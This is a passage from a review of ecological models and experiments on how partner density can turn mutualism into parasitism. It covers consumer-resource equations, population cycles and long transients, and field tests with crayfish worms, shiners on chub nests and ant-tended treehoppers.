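All these models use the density of a species in place of what it supplies, a shortcut Revilla objects to. Holland and DeAngelis write the gains and losses as functions of resources in the general version of their 2010 model, but they substitute densities before analyzing the model. Revilla's model of two-way exchange tracks the resources instead, and overexploitation never occurs in it.

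Revilla's derivation for pollination shows where a levelling-off benefit comes from. Each plant produces flowers at a rate α. Unvisited flowers wither at a rate ω, and each pollinator visits flowers at a rate β. If a visited flower closes, the number of open flowers F changes according to

dF/dt = αP − ωF − βFN

where P is the density of the plants and N that of the pollinators. Setting dF/dt to zero, as before, gives F = αP/(ω + βN). The number of flowers pollinated per plant is then

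βFN/P = αN/(ω/β + N)

This is the levelling-off curve used throughout the earlier sections. Its ceiling is the rate at which a plant can make flowers, and its half-saturation density is ω/β. Adding pollinators eventually stops helping because the plant cannot replace flowers any faster. The objection therefore does not rule out the curve shape that earlier modellers borrowed from models of predators, at least for services of this kind.

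The derivation also links the point of change to quantities a botanist can measure. An earlier example had a ceiling of 0.6, a half-saturation density of 0.3 and a cost of 0.02 per unit of partner density, so pollinators became harmful at 29.7. If flowers withered twice as fast, the half-saturation density would double, but the point of change would move only to 29.4, because at high pollinator densities almost every flower gets a visit before it withers. If plants made half as many flowers, the ceiling would halve and the point of change would fall to 14.7. The cost is an addition to Revilla's basic model, which includes no harm to the plant. Making more flowers would also use energy, which could lower the density the plant reaches alone.

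Revilla considers one way in which crowding could reduce the benefit. If numerous consumers interfere with the producer, its output might fall to α/(1 + γN), where γ measures the interference. The benefit per plant then becomes

αN/[(1 + γN)(ω/β + N)]

The benefit rises, peaks and declines towards zero. Apart from a constant factor, this is the one-peaked formula that Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein proposed in 2002. In both formulas the benefit never becomes negative, so interference with production cannot create parasitism unless the partner also causes a loss.

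Extinction thresholds still occur in Revilla's equations. When one or both partners are obligate, the equations can have a saddle point, and populations that start below the threshold die out for lack of help. The assumption that a consumer's intake does not depend on how many others are feeding no longer holds. In the 2010 equations, each member of an exploiter population of 80 gets as much from a few remaining suppliers as a lone exploiter would. If the suppliers' output is limited, each of the 80 gets only a small share. The exploiters would then run short of food sooner, which might slow or prevent some of the collapses in the earlier examples.

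In simulations, Revilla's simplified equations led to the same equilibria as the full ones, by similar routes, but Revilla had chosen slow rates for the populations and faster ones for the resources, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. The approximation would fail for consumers that live no longer than the resource, such as adult mayflies.

### When the nutrient feeds the fungus

The model of Dulay and colleagues keeps track of the soil nutrient itself. In the version they analyze, the total supply of nitrogen, S, is fixed, and whatever the plants and fungi do not contain is free in the soil:

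free nitrogen = S − 0.027P − 0.069A

The two numbers are the grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon in plants and in fungi, and the model applies them to biomass. The fungus speeds up the plant's uptake of free nitrogen and consumes some of the plant in return.

The table uses values from one of their illustrations and their equilibrium formulas. Biomass is in grams. Benefit and cost are effects on the plant's growth rate, in percent per day, and the benefit accounts for the nitrogen the fungus holds.

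| Nitrogen supply (g/m²) | Plant alone | Plant with fungus | Fungus | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 1.7 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 4.3 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 1.4 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| 1.6 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 9.2 | 1.79 | 2.40 |

The fungus changes from a help to a burden when the nitrogen supply rises above about 1.3 grams per square metre. Richer soil has the same effect in Neuhauser and Fargione's model, but for a different reason. Here, the benefit increases with the nitrogen supply, but the cost increases faster because there is more fungus. The fungus holds steady only when the plant's biomass is 29.6 grams, so extra nitrogen that would have produced more plants produces more fungus instead.

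If the fungus stayed at 1.7 grams while the supply rose from 1.0 to 1.4, the plant would reach about 45 grams, compared with 33 without the fungus, and the fungus would be as helpful as before. In this model, fertilizer makes the fungus harmful only by increasing the fungus's density. In Neuhauser and Fargione's example, however, the fungus would become harmful between K = 2 and K = 3 even if its biomass stayed constant.

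An outside change can thus change the sign of the interaction by altering the partner's numbers as well as the value of its help. To tell which had happened, researchers comparing fertilized plots with and without the fungus would also have to measure the fungus or keep its biomass constant. If plants respond to fertilizer by shedding their fungi, as Bronstein reports for phosphorus, the increase that Dulay and colleagues' model predicts may never occur.

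Reducing the nitrogen supply can end the partnership instead of strengthening it. With the values in the table, the fungus cannot persist when the supply is below about 0.93, although the plant can still live alone. The interaction is mutualistic only at supplies between 0.93 and 1.3. When Dulay and colleagues reduced the supply by 20% in their simulations, 75% of the pairs with a minimum density for survival could no longer coexist.

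The limits of this range are also sensitive to the fungus's maximum consumption rate. If that rate were 0.11 a day instead of 0.10, the fungus would become harmful at a supply of 1.06 instead of 1.3. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about two, so they are not precise enough to locate the point of change in a real field.

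## Cycles, thresholds and delayed shifts

A change in density can reverse the sign of an interaction, and the new sign then changes the densities. Becks and colleagues call this loop a density–symbiosis feedback. Suppose that species 1 always benefits species 2, but species 2 benefits species 1 only when species 2 is rare. If both start out rare, both grow. Once species 2 is numerous enough to do harm, species 1 declines. Species 2 then loses the benefit it got from species 1 and declines too, until it is rare enough for the interaction to become mutualistic again.

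The loop can also stabilize the populations. Becks and colleagues expect this to happen with ants and aphids. As the number of ants per aphid rises, each ant gets less honeydew, and growth stops first in the aphids and then in the ants. Whether two populations settle or keep cycling depends on how quickly each responds to the other and how each responds to its own density.

### A model with two food supplies

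In Becks and colleagues' model, each species eats its own resource, and the two species also affect each other directly. If R₁ is the amount of food available to species 1, then

dR₁/dt = R₁(1 − R₁) − a₁R₁N₁/(1 + a₁h₁R₁)

per-capita growth rate of species 1 = a₁R₁/(1 + a₁h₁R₁) − d₁ + bN₂ − cN₂²

When nothing eats it, the food grows to a ceiling of 1. The fraction in the second equation is what each member of species 1 eats. It follows the levelling-off curve from the first section, where a₁ is the rate at which a consumer finds food and h₁ is the time it needs to handle each unit. Here d₁ is a death rate, not self-limitation, and crowding acts only by making food scarce. The last two terms are the benefit and the cost of the partner, which becomes harmful above a density of b/c, as in the earlier worked example. Species 2 and its food follow equations of the same form.

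In the run that Becks and colleagues present, all four quantities cycle. The two species peak at different times, so their effects on each other also change sign at different times. Within one cycle, the interaction passes through commensalism, mutualism and parasitism.

The change of sign may not be the only cause of these cycles. Each species and its food form the predator–prey model of Rosenzweig and MacArthur, which can cycle without any partner. Finding out what the partners contribute would require running the same equations with an interaction whose sign never changes. Becks and colleagues recommend such comparisons for simulations and experiments.

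A delay can also come from an animal's life stages. Revilla and Encinas–Viso model a pollinator whose larvae eat the plants that the adults pollinate. Lasting cycles occur only if the larvae eat enough. If the larvae mature faster, the cycles give way to steady coexistence, and the larvae must then eat more for the cycles to return. The cycles also disappear if the plant benefits too little from pollination, so they depend on both pollination and larval feeding.

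### Two partners that cannot live alone

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Oscillations and Transient Dynamics Caused by Saturating Density-Dependent Benefits and Costs*, obtained cycles without food supplies or life stages. In their model, the benefit raises births and the cost raises deaths:

per-capita growth rate of species 1 = [r + bN₂/(h + N₂)](1 − aN₁) − cN₂/(h + N₁) − d

The first bracket is the birth rate, which is r without a partner. The partner adds an amount that levels off at b. Crowding reduces all births, including those the partner adds, and stops them when N₁ reaches 1/a. The loss to partners has the same form as in Holland and DeAngelis's two-way model, so it keeps rising with the number of partners. Song and colleagues study obligate partners, so the death rate d is higher than r.

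They set a = 0.45, h = 0.5, r = 0.004 and d = 0.01 for both species and varied b and c. Extinction is always a possible outcome, because obligate partners cannot recover when both are very rare. The table shows how the other outcomes change as c rises with b fixed at 0.5.

| Gap between benefit and cost | Possible long-run outcomes besides extinction |
|---|---|
| Very wide | Steady coexistence at equal densities |
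| Wide | The same, or steady coexistence at unequal densities after shrinking oscillations |
| Intermediate | Steady coexistence at equal densities, or lasting cycles |
| Narrow | Lasting cycles only |
| Very narrow | None |

Where several outcomes are possible, the starting densities determine which one occurs and which species is more common. Solving the equations shows that each species settles at about 1.73 when c is 0.1 and at 1.32 when c is 0.192. This equal equilibrium becomes a saddle point when c passes about 0.203 and disappears at about 0.44. Both species therefore die out while b is still larger than c, because the benefit must also offset crowding and the shortage of births.

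If b is only 0.05, steady coexistence at equal densities is instead the first to disappear. The two unequal steady states remain, then turn into cycles when the gap narrows further.

Song and colleagues describe one cycle with b = 0.5 and c = 0.192. While both species are rare, crowding is weak and both grow. The benefit to the less common species then levels off, while the harm from its partners keeps rising with their number, so the less common species begins to decline. The more common species grows for a while longer, then declines too for lack of help. Its decline reduces the harm to the less common species, which recovers first.

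The delay occurs because the more common species declines slowly. With these values, a species that has become very rare can recover only when its partner's density falls below about 0.78. But the partner, with almost no help from the rare species, loses only 0.7 to 0.8% of its population per unit of time. It takes about 56 units of time to fall from 1.2 to 0.78, and in the meantime the rare species shrinks by about 94%, which a small real population might not survive.

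Song and colleagues call the interaction mutualistic when both populations grow and antagonistic when at least one declines. This attributes the effects of crowding and the shortage of births to the partner. For example, when species 1 is very rare, species 2 declines even though it gains slightly more from species 1 than it loses. The partners therefore help each other, as measured by total effect, for more of the cycle than these labels suggest.

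Unequal benefits also change the outcome. When the two values of b add up to 1, a moderate difference between them leaves a single form of coexistence, in which the species with the larger benefit is more common. If the difference is extreme, the species with the smaller benefit dies out and its partner follows. But when the two values add up to only 0.1 and costs are high, a pair that would die out with equal benefits can survive with unequal ones, and the species with the smaller benefit is then more common.

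### Long pauses before a change

Populations can also stay almost constant for a long time and then change abruptly, even though no parameter changes. Ecologists call the first stage a long transient. In one of Song and colleagues' runs, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.192, the two species started at densities of 0.0724 and 0.0001. Both stayed at a low, nearly constant density for about 1,500 generations, then rose to the high-density equilibrium.

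The populations paused because they had come close to a saddle point, where growth rates are almost zero. With these values, the saddle point is at a density of about 0.01 for each species. Once populations are near it, their distance from it grows by only about 0.6% per unit of time. Starting ten times closer to the separatrix lengthens the pause by about 400 units of time. Such a long pause therefore requires starting densities very close to the separatrix, and random disturbances could easily cut it short in a real population.

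In another run, Song and colleagues raised b to 0.506 for species 1 and lowered it to 0.494 for species 2. Both species started at 2, fell quickly, and then stayed almost constant for about 6,000 generations before they began to oscillate. With equal benefits, the model has a stable equilibrium in this range. The slight inequality is just enough to remove it, but growth rates near its former position are still close to zero, so the populations change very slowly there. Mathematicians call this a ghost of the equilibrium. The pause gets longer as the parameters get closer to the values at which the equilibrium vanished, and roughly doubles when that distance is cut to a quarter.

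Song and colleagues appear to count each unit of model time as a generation. At the death rates in their equations, an individual would live for about 73 units near the low-density saddle point and about 7 near the ghost. The pause near the saddle point would then last about 20 lifetimes, and the pause near the ghost about 900.

Oscillations can be temporary too. When the benefit b for species 1 is 0.53187, the populations cycle indefinitely and pause near a saddle point in each cycle. At 0.53188, they oscillate and linger for about 5,200 generations, then switch abruptly to a cycle in which the other species is more common. No ecologist could measure b precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. In a third run, oscillations that looked sustainable ended in extinction.

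### What holds for any two-species model

Mian and colleagues looked for results that do not depend on particular formulas. One, mentioned in the section on two-way exchange, is that a saddle point lies between a stable state with both species and a stable state with only one on the same zero-growth line. More generally, saddle points alternate with other equilibria along each zero-growth line, given the same assumptions about the lines and provided that no more than two lines, counting the axes, meet at any point.

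The proof uses the directions of growth around an equilibrium. The two lines divide the area around it into four regions: one where both species grow, one where both decline, and two where one grows while the other declines. The clockwise order of these regions around a saddle point is the opposite of their order around any other equilibrium. The order reverses from each crossing of the lines to the next.

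Song and colleagues' model fits the rule, since it has three saddle points when it has three stable forms of coexistence. The rule does not imply that every equilibrium between two saddle points is stable, but Mian and colleagues show that this is true if each species' own density always lowers its per-capita growth rate.

Second, if each species raises the other's growth rate at an equilibrium, no cycle can surround that equilibrium within a region where these effects, and each species' effect on its own growth rate, do not change sign. To see why cycles are impossible if the species help each other at all densities, suppose both populations are growing. Species 1 cannot decline until its growth rate falls to zero, but at that moment species 2 is still growing, which pushes the growth rate of species 1 up again. The same is true of species 2, so neither population ever declines, whereas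 in a cycle both would have to.

A cycle can still pass through a region of mutualism if the signs of the interaction change elsewhere on the cycle. But a change from mutualism to parasitism does not by itself produce a cycle. Mian and colleagues also prove that two species cannot cycle if each species' own density lowers its per-capita growth rate everywhere, or if each raises it everywhere. The proof uses the shrinking-area argument from the section on one-way exchange. This result rules out cycles in the worked example with the threshold b/c, because self-limitation there is constant, even though the partner's effect changes sign.

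In Song and colleagues' model, a species' own density can raise its growth rate because more suppliers share the cost. If benefits and costs are instead proportional to the partner's density, a species' own density always lowers its growth rate, and Song and colleagues prove that lasting cycles cannot then occur. This result does not apply to Becks and colleagues' model because it has four changing quantities instead of two.

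### One cycle in numbers

Mian and colleagues illustrate a cycle with these equations:

per-capita growth rate of species 1 = 13.69 − 0.25(N₂ − 4)² − 0.36N₁

per-capita growth rate of species 2 = −9 − 0.04(N₂ − 16)² + N₁

The first equation is the earlier example of how the tests of harm disagree. Species 2 benefits species 1 overall until N₂ reaches 8. Without species 2, species 1 settles at 26.9.

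Species 2 cannot survive without species 1, which always benefits it. The growth rate of species 2 rises with its own density up to a density of 16 and falls above that, so the rule against cycles does not apply. When species 2 is very rare, it can increase only if the density of species 1 is above about 19.2.

The two zero-growth lines cross once, where both species have a density of about 10.3. This equilibrium is unstable, and small deviations grow by about 19% each time the populations circle it. The populations also cannot increase without limit, and Mian and colleagues prove that they must approach a cycle. In their two examples, populations that start at densities of 2 and 6 spiral inward to the cycle, and those that start at 7 and 10 spiral outward to it.

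Solving the equations numerically gives approximately the following cycle. The total effects come from unrounded densities, and time has no particular unit.

| Time | Species 1 | Species 2 | Total effect of species 2 on species 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 3 | +4 |
| 0.08 | 26 | 5 | +4 |
| 0.14 | 24 | 12 | −14 |
| 0.18 | 9 | 17 | −36 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 13 | −16 |
| 0.32 | 4 | 7 | +2 |
| 0.38 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
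| 0.46 | 16 | 3 | +4 |

At first, both species grow and help each other. Species 1 peaks at about 28, just as species 2 becomes a net burden. Species 2 then more than doubles, and species 1 loses about nine tenths of its population. With so little help from species 1, species 2 declines too. By the time species 2 falls below 8, species 1 has begun to recover.

Species 2 has a net positive effect on species 1 for about 60% of the cycle, but the harmful stage is so severe that species 1 averages a density of only about 12, less than half of what it would reach alone. The model is mutualistic by Mian and colleagues' definition, but species 1 is a victim if the equilibrium comparison is applied to averages over the cycle.

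The cycle also depends on the parameter values. If the density at which species 2 grows best is 14 instead of 16, the equilibrium becomes stable, at about 9.5 for species 1 and 10.4 for species 2. Mian and colleagues do not fit the equations to any real pair of species.

### Judging an interaction from a short record

An ecologist who studied this pair at a random moment would probably find that species 2 was helping species 1, while one who removed species 2 during the harmful stage would find that it was hurting species 1. Both would be right about the moment they studied. To learn whether species 1 gains or loses in the long run, they would need observations from at least one whole cycle, or a population of species 1 kept permanently without species 2.

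Population counts can also be misleading about how the two species interact. Becks and colleagues note that an exploiter's peaks typically follow its victim's by a quarter of a cycle, while mutualists may rise and fall together. In the example above, species 2 peaks about a sixth of a cycle after species 1, so species 1 looks much like prey, and the long stage of mutual help can't be seen in the counts. Species that evolve in response to each other can produce similar patterns.

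A steady record doesn't prove that populations will stay in their current state either, because in the runs with long pauses, densities hardly changed while the populations were already moving toward another state. After such a shift, researchers might look for a change in climate or soil, as the previous section would suggest, and find none.

Becks and colleagues call for frequent counts over many generations to detect the feedback. They suggest comparing cultures in which the sign of the interaction can change with cultures kept under conditions that fix it. They add that only a few systems have data on how benefits and costs vary with density. Mian and colleagues know of no reported evidence of sustained population cycles driven by mutualism, and they note that long, precise records of mutualists are scarce.

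Yurtsev, Conwill and Gore (2016), in *Oscillatory dynamics in a bacterial cross-protection mutualism*, studied two strains of *Escherichia coli* that protect each other by breaking down different antibiotics. According to *Migration alters oscillatory dynamics and promotes survival in connected bacterial populations*, a later study of the same system, the strains cycle over a broad range of antibiotic concentrations when researchers dilute the cultures every day. Ross, Klausmeier and Venturelli (2024), in *Metabolic interplay drives population cycles in a cross-feeding microbial community*, report that the strains do not cycle without the dilution.

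Ross and colleagues grew two other strains of *E. coli*, each of which needs an amino acid that the other releases. They transferred the cultures to fresh medium daily for ten days. When they added small amounts of the amino acids, the strains alternated in abundance, with a full cycle every two days. In their model, fitted to the data, the cycles continue even with constant dilution. The cycles arise because each strain releases its partner's amino acid mainly when it is short of the one it needs itself, not because a partner becomes harmful at high density. At most moments only one strain benefits, though both do over a whole cycle.

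The long pauses are harder to test. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* followed 24 replicate cultures for 90 days. In each, one strain of *E. coli* supplied another with an amino acid. Cultures diluted tenfold every two days settled at about 99% suppliers, while the mix in those diluted every ten days fluctuated irregularly. A tenfold dilution allows about 3.3 doublings, so even the cultures diluted every two days went through only about 150 generations, a tenth of the shorter pause that Song and colleagues describe.

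## Field and laboratory tests

Population cycles take many generations to observe, but ecologists can test the benefit and cost curves behind them in a single season. They keep one species with several densities of its partner, including zero, and measure how well it does at each. Comparing the result at each density with the result at zero gives the partner's total effect, and comparing it with the result at the next higher density gives a rough marginal effect. These experiments rarely last long enough to compare equilibria. Most also measure the growth, survival or egg production of individuals instead of the population's growth rate, so ecologists have to infer harm to the population from harm to its members.

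### Worms that clean crayfish

Many crayfish carry branchiobdellidans, small worms closely related to leeches. Skelton (2015), in *Towards an understanding of symbiont natural history through studies of crayfish*, reports that most of these worms graze on the algae, bacteria and debris that collect on the shell and in the gill chamber. *Ectosymbionts improve host gill function in a freshwater cleaning symbiosis* (2024) reports that this cleaning benefits the crayfish's gills. At least one species of worm also feeds on crayfish tissue or blood, as researchers showed in 1969 using radioactive tracers.

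*Complex effects in a cleaning symbiosis* (Creed, Brown and Rollins, 2009) reports a 2008 field experiment in North Carolina in which each crayfish received 0, 4 or 12 worms. The crayfish with 4 worms grew the most, and those with 12 grew less than those with none, so the total effect on growth must change from positive to negative somewhere between 4 and 12 worms. The best number of worms is less certain, since 2 or 7 might have been better than 4.

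Skelton reports that the same research group found this pattern with two pairs of species in two watersheds. Crayfish with more worms also had more gill scars. Farrell (2012), in *Partner control and environmental fouling in the crayfish-branchiobdellid symbiosis*, attributes the gill damage to crowded worms that run short of other food. This mechanism resembles the one in the consumer–resource models, in which harm to the supplier increases because more partners feed on it.

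The evidence for a benefit at moderate densities is stronger than the evidence for harm at high densities. Skelton writes that heavily infested crayfish consistently grew less than crayfish without worms, but the difference was not statistically significant in some experiments. Creed and colleagues call the interaction at 12 worms weak parasitism.

Even that may be too strong, because crayfish survival was higher in both groups with worms than in the group without. Crayfish with 12 worms grew less but died less often. If slower growth reduced the number of eggs per survivor by 10% and the worms raised survival by 20%, the crayfish would lay 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as many eggs as they would without worms, a small net benefit. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could produce either a net benefit or a net harm.

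Wild crayfish may seldom carry enough worms to be harmed. In the Ecological Society of America's *Worm and Crayfish mutualism effects entire stream ecosystems*, Creed gives 3 to 6 worms as a normal number. The experimenters chose 12 as a high density because they usually found fewer at their sites. However, Skelton notes that crayfish in some other populations regularly carry hundreds of worms.

The population density at which mutualism turns into parasitism probably also differs between species. When red swamp crayfish lived in outdoor tanks with the worm *Cambarincola barbarae*, the worms multiplied and the crayfish grew faster than those without worms. The interaction did not become parasitic even at high worm densities.

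### Shiners on chub nests

In some streams of the south-eastern United States, male bluehead chubs build nests by piling up gravel with their mouths, and smaller fish called yellowfin shiners spawn in the same nests. The chubs can benefit because predators that raid a nest full of shiner eggs are less likely to eat the chub eggs.

Silknetter, Kanno and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Mutualism or parasitism* with 12 fenced sections of a creek, using each section twice. Each section held 2 male and 15 female chubs, two larger fish that eat eggs, and 0, 15 or 80 shiners. Three days after a nest appeared, the researchers collected its eggs and identified their species from DNA. They ran eight trials with each number of shiners, but the chubs did not build a nest in every trial.

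| Shiners | Nests | Chub eggs per nest | Standard error | Shiner eggs per nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 146 | 81 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 80 | 7 | 400 | 298 | 672 |

The shiners' total effect was a loss of 146 chub eggs at the low density and a gain of 254 at the high one. This shift is the opposite of the one in crayfish, but it matches the earlier example of ants that harm aphids when rare and help them when common. Silknetter and colleagues had expected a few shiners to make no difference. They suggest that even a small group attracts predators, because shiners spawn conspicuously for days, but that only a large group lays enough eggs to protect the chubs' eggs.

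Silknetter and colleagues never saw the larger fish disturb a nest, although most nests contained young salamanders and predatory invertebrates. They acknowledge that female chubs might instead have refused to spawn when predators were present. An experiment that also included streams without egg-eaters could help distinguish these explanations.

The results are also less certain than the reported p-values, all below 0.0001, suggest. These values come from a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. For seven nests averaging 400 eggs, the model implies a standard error of about 8, but the observed one was 298. If each difference between two averages is simply divided by its standard error, the result is 0.8 for the benefit at 80 shiners and 1.8 for the harm at 15 shiners, while researchers usually look for about 2. This comparison is crude for such uneven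 counts, but it suggests that the experiment needs repeating with more nests.

If the averages are right, the threshold lies between 15 and 80 shiners. A straight line between those two points would put it near 39. Silknetter and colleagues know of no reason that even more shiner eggs would harm the chubs, so they do not predict a second threshold at higher densities.

### Ants, treehoppers and aphids

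Many experiments on ants and the sap-feeding insects they protect vary the number of sap-feeders rather than the number of ants, so they test how the benefit of protection depends on the density of the protected species.

In *Mechanisms and density dependence of benefit in an ant–membracid mutualism*, Morales (2000) studied treehoppers on 60 goldenrod plants in Connecticut. Net bags kept out wild predators, and a small opening at the bottom let ants climb in. Morales blocked ants from some plants with a sticky barrier and added a lacewing larva, which eats treehoppers, to some, creating four treatments: ants with a predator, ants alone, a predator alone, and neither. Morales counted the treehoppers at the start and again about seven weeks later.

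Over all group sizes, ants increased the treehoppers' survival 8.8-fold when a predator was present and 2.3-fold when there was none. The table gives the number of survivors predicted by the lines Morales fitted to the counts.

| Treehoppers at the start | Predator, ants | Predator, no ants | No predator, ants | No predator, no ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 1 | 63 | 6 |
| 200 | 98 | 5 | 113 | 28 |
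| 500 | 212 | 36 | 244 | 188 |

In groups without a predator, ants saved about 57% of the treehoppers when the group had 100 members, but only about 11% when it had 500. Large groups attracted more ants in total but fewer per treehopper, which may explain why each treehopper benefited less.

Morales repeated the experiment without predators on 54 plants in 1997 and again found that the benefit shrank in larger groups. The fitted lines for that year cross at about 250 treehoppers, and above that number they predict more survivors without ants. The smaller benefit is well supported, but the evidence that ants harm large groups is weak, because Morales tested whether the lines had different slopes, not whether large groups did worse with ants than without them.

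In this experiment, Morales only compared plants that ants could reach with plants they could not, and did not measure a cost to the treehoppers. The experiment therefore does not show that too many ants are harmful, although Becks and colleagues cite it as evidence that the benefit to treehoppers levels off at high ant densities while the cost keeps rising.

*Density-dependent mutualism in an aphid-ant interaction* describes a similar result from a 1989 experiment with aphid populations that ranged from sparse to dense. Ants improved the growth of small populations, but the benefit decreased or disappeared in larger ones, which had fewer ants per aphid. The experiment found no harm to the aphids. The ants did not reduce the number of predators at any aphid density, so they must have helped in some other way.

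A shortage of ants can still reduce a treehopper population. Cushman and Whitham, in *Competition mediating the outcome of a mutualism*, added treehoppers to plants and found that 45–59% fewer ants tended the groups. Predatory spiders increased by 63%, and the average number of young treehoppers per plant fell by 59%. The ants remained helpful, but there were too few of them, so the treehoppers harmed one another by competing for protection, much as consumers in Revilla's model compete for limited food.

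The benefit sometimes increases with group size. Cushman and Whitham (1989), in *Conditional mutualism in a membracid-ant association*, found that in 1985 and 1987, young treehoppers benefited more from ants in large groups than in small ones. *Model selection analysis of temporal variation in benefit for an ant-tended treehopper* notes that few studies have examined why this pattern varies.

### Separating the costs from the benefits

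A partner that protects against enemies provides less benefit when there are none, which makes any costs easier to see. In *Context-dependence in an ant-aphid mutualism*, Yoo and Holway (2011) examined how aphids respond to more intense tending by ants when predators are absent. Several studies, including theirs, found that tending has direct costs under these conditions. Tended aphids may be smaller, have fewer or smaller embryos, or begin to reproduce later. In other experiments, however, aphids did better with ants even without predators, as Morales's treehoppers did.

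To show that density matters, a test must find that harm from the ants increases with the number of ants per aphid. Finding harm in a place without predators is not enough, because the harm might be the same with 5 ants as with 50. Becks and colleagues cite Yoo and Holway for a shift from mutualism to commensalism, or to no effect on either species, as the number of ants per aphid rises. This loss of benefit is a weaker result than parasitism.

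Becks and colleagues cite experiments by Horas and colleagues as an example of separating costs from benefits by comparing population growth under different conditions. Keeping ciliates and their algae in dim light, as suggested earlier, would allow a similar separation. Crowded algae may harm their host, and Becks and colleagues also expect crowded ciliates to harm their algae. When ciliates are crowded, they compete for food and have fewer nutrients to give their algae, so the algae might do better outside their hosts. Testing both predictions would require varying the densities of both ciliates and algae.

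The interaction between a palm and a mammal that spreads its seeds may be a clearer case of harm. Becks and colleagues cite work by Muñoz-Gallego and colleagues in which the outcome ranges, depending on density, from seed dispersal to the collapse of the palm's reproduction. As with other long-lived plants, however, the palm population would decline only as adults died.

### Other reasons for a change of sign

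Experiments also have to separate the effect of density from changes in the environment, which can reverse the sign of an interaction even when the number of partners stays the same. In an experiment on *Cordia nodosa*, a tropical plant that houses ants, the ants increased the plant's growth when leaf-eating insects were present and decreased it when those insects were absent.

Becks and colleagues describe a similar case in *Daphnia* that carry a microscopic gut parasite, which can affect how susceptible they are to a more dangerous fungus. The gut parasite's net effect on its host is negative when the fungus and the host's food are scarce, and positive when dangerous parasites are common. The density that changes in this case is that of a third species.

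Food supply can also change how a partner behaves. When Offenberg (2001) gave honey to ants that were tending aphids, the ants tended the aphids less and ate about eight times as many. Giving the ants other prey did not significantly change how many aphids they ate. An ecologist comparing sites with many and few ants could mistake an effect of food supply for an effect of density.

Crayfish benefit from worms mainly when the worms have something to clean off them. Skelton reports that Korean crayfish grew faster with worms when conditions favoured microbial growth on their shells, but the same worms had no measurable effect when microbes grew poorly. In another laboratory experiment, lasting 115 days, a different kind of worm had no effect on its host's growth, moulting or stamina. These results are consistent with the field experiments, since the threshold would be lower where there is less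 to clean.

The outcome also depends on which species the partner is. Ohm and Miller (2014), in *Balancing anti-herbivore benefits and anti-pollinator costs of defensive mutualists*, studied the tree cholla, a cactus in New Mexico that feeds ants with nectar. One ant species defends the cactus well and another defends it poorly, but both drive away pollinating bees. Ohm and Miller let ants onto some branches but not others on 17 cacti with the better defender and 16 with the poorer one. Both ants reduced seed mass, and the poorer defender also reduced the number of seeds.

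Ohm and Miller then combined these costs with the benefits to growth in a model of the plant's whole life. The better defender had a neutral to positive effect overall, and the poorer one was a parasite on the plant's reproduction. Such a model comes closer to the total effect on population growth than a seed count does, and the same method could show whether 12 worms harm a crayfish population by slowing growth or help it by improving survival. But Ohm and Miller compared branches with and without ants, so they did not test whether a larger colony of the better defender would also become harmful.

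The effects of age can also be mistaken for effects of density. According to *The rules for symbiont community assembly change along a mutualism-parasitism continuum*, worms may parasitize young crayfish or have no effect on them, but become beneficial as their hosts age. The number of worms also changes with the host's age. If older crayfish carry more worms and benefit more from them, a survey would find the healthiest hosts among those with the most worms, even if each additional worm did harm. Similarly, Cushman and Whitham found that ants directly benefited young treehoppers but detected no direct benefit to the survival of adults. The average effect of the same number of ants could therefore change over a summer as the treehoppers matured.

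Randomly assigning densities within one age group avoids most of these problems. Creed and colleagues assigned their crayfish to treatments at random, and Silknetter and colleagues kept the number and approximate size of the chubs the same in all treatments. Such experiments provide better evidence about density than field surveys, but their results apply only to the conditions tested.

### Why presence and absence are not enough

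The simplest experiment on a mutualism is to remove the partner and compare the results. This gives only one point on the curve, and many curves pass through that point, so it does not show where the effect changes sign. The table compares the curve from the earlier worked example, 1.5N − 0.2N², with a straight line, 0.3N, and a curve that levels off, 2N/(0.67 + N).

| Partner density (N) | Humped curve | Straight line | Levelling-off curve |
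|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| 6 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 9 | −2.7 | +2.7 | +1.9 |

An experiment that compared partner densities of 0 and 6 would find a total effect of 1.8 in all three cases. Adding a density of 3 would reveal the hump, because only the humped curve is higher at 3 than at 6. But a hump does not prove that harm follows, as explained earlier. Researchers would have to include a density above the threshold, such as 9, to observe the harm.

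Testing only two densities can be misleading. If Silknetter and colleagues had used only 0 and 15 shiners in the chub experiment, they would have concluded that shiners are parasites, whereas with only 0 and 80 they would have concluded that shiners are mutualists. Similarly, an experiment with 0 and 4 worms would have shown that worms help crayfish grow, and one with 0 and 12 that they hinder growth.

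*Reduced aggression and foraging efficiency of invasive signal crayfish* describes a ten-week comparison of crayfish with and without worms, with 40 animals in each group. The infested crayfish carried 21, 28, 65, 101 or 154 worms, depending on their size, to match wild crayfish of the same size. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a natural infestation, but even with 80 animals it can't locate the number of worms at which mutualism turns into parasitism. Larger crayfish carried more worms, so any difference between lightly and heavily infested animals could be due to size.

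Three densities are enough to show that an effect changes sign, but they locate the change only roughly. In the New River experiment, the threshold could be anywhere between 4 and 12 worms. Adding a group with 8 worms would halve that range but require more enclosures or fewer crayfish per treatment. Morales instead used treehopper groups of many sizes and fitted a line through the results. This is more efficient if the curve is simple, but a straight line cannot show an effect that rises and then falls as density increases.

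Densities can also drift during an experiment. In *The effects of environmental context and initial density on symbiont populations*, Thomas and Creed (2013) varied the starting number of worms on crayfish and the amount of fouling, the film of microbes and debris that the worms eat. Fouling affected the size of the worm population, including young worms, more than the starting number did. Worms reproduce on their hosts, and crayfish remove some of them, so a crayfish that starts with 12 worms may not keep 12. Researchers would therefore have to count the partners repeatedly and either restore the intended number or use the average in their analysis.

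An experiment testing whether a partner can ever become harmful should include densities well above natural ones. Finding out whether the partner is harmful in the wild also requires a field survey of how often wild populations reach the density at which harm begins.

### What remains untested: basins and cycles

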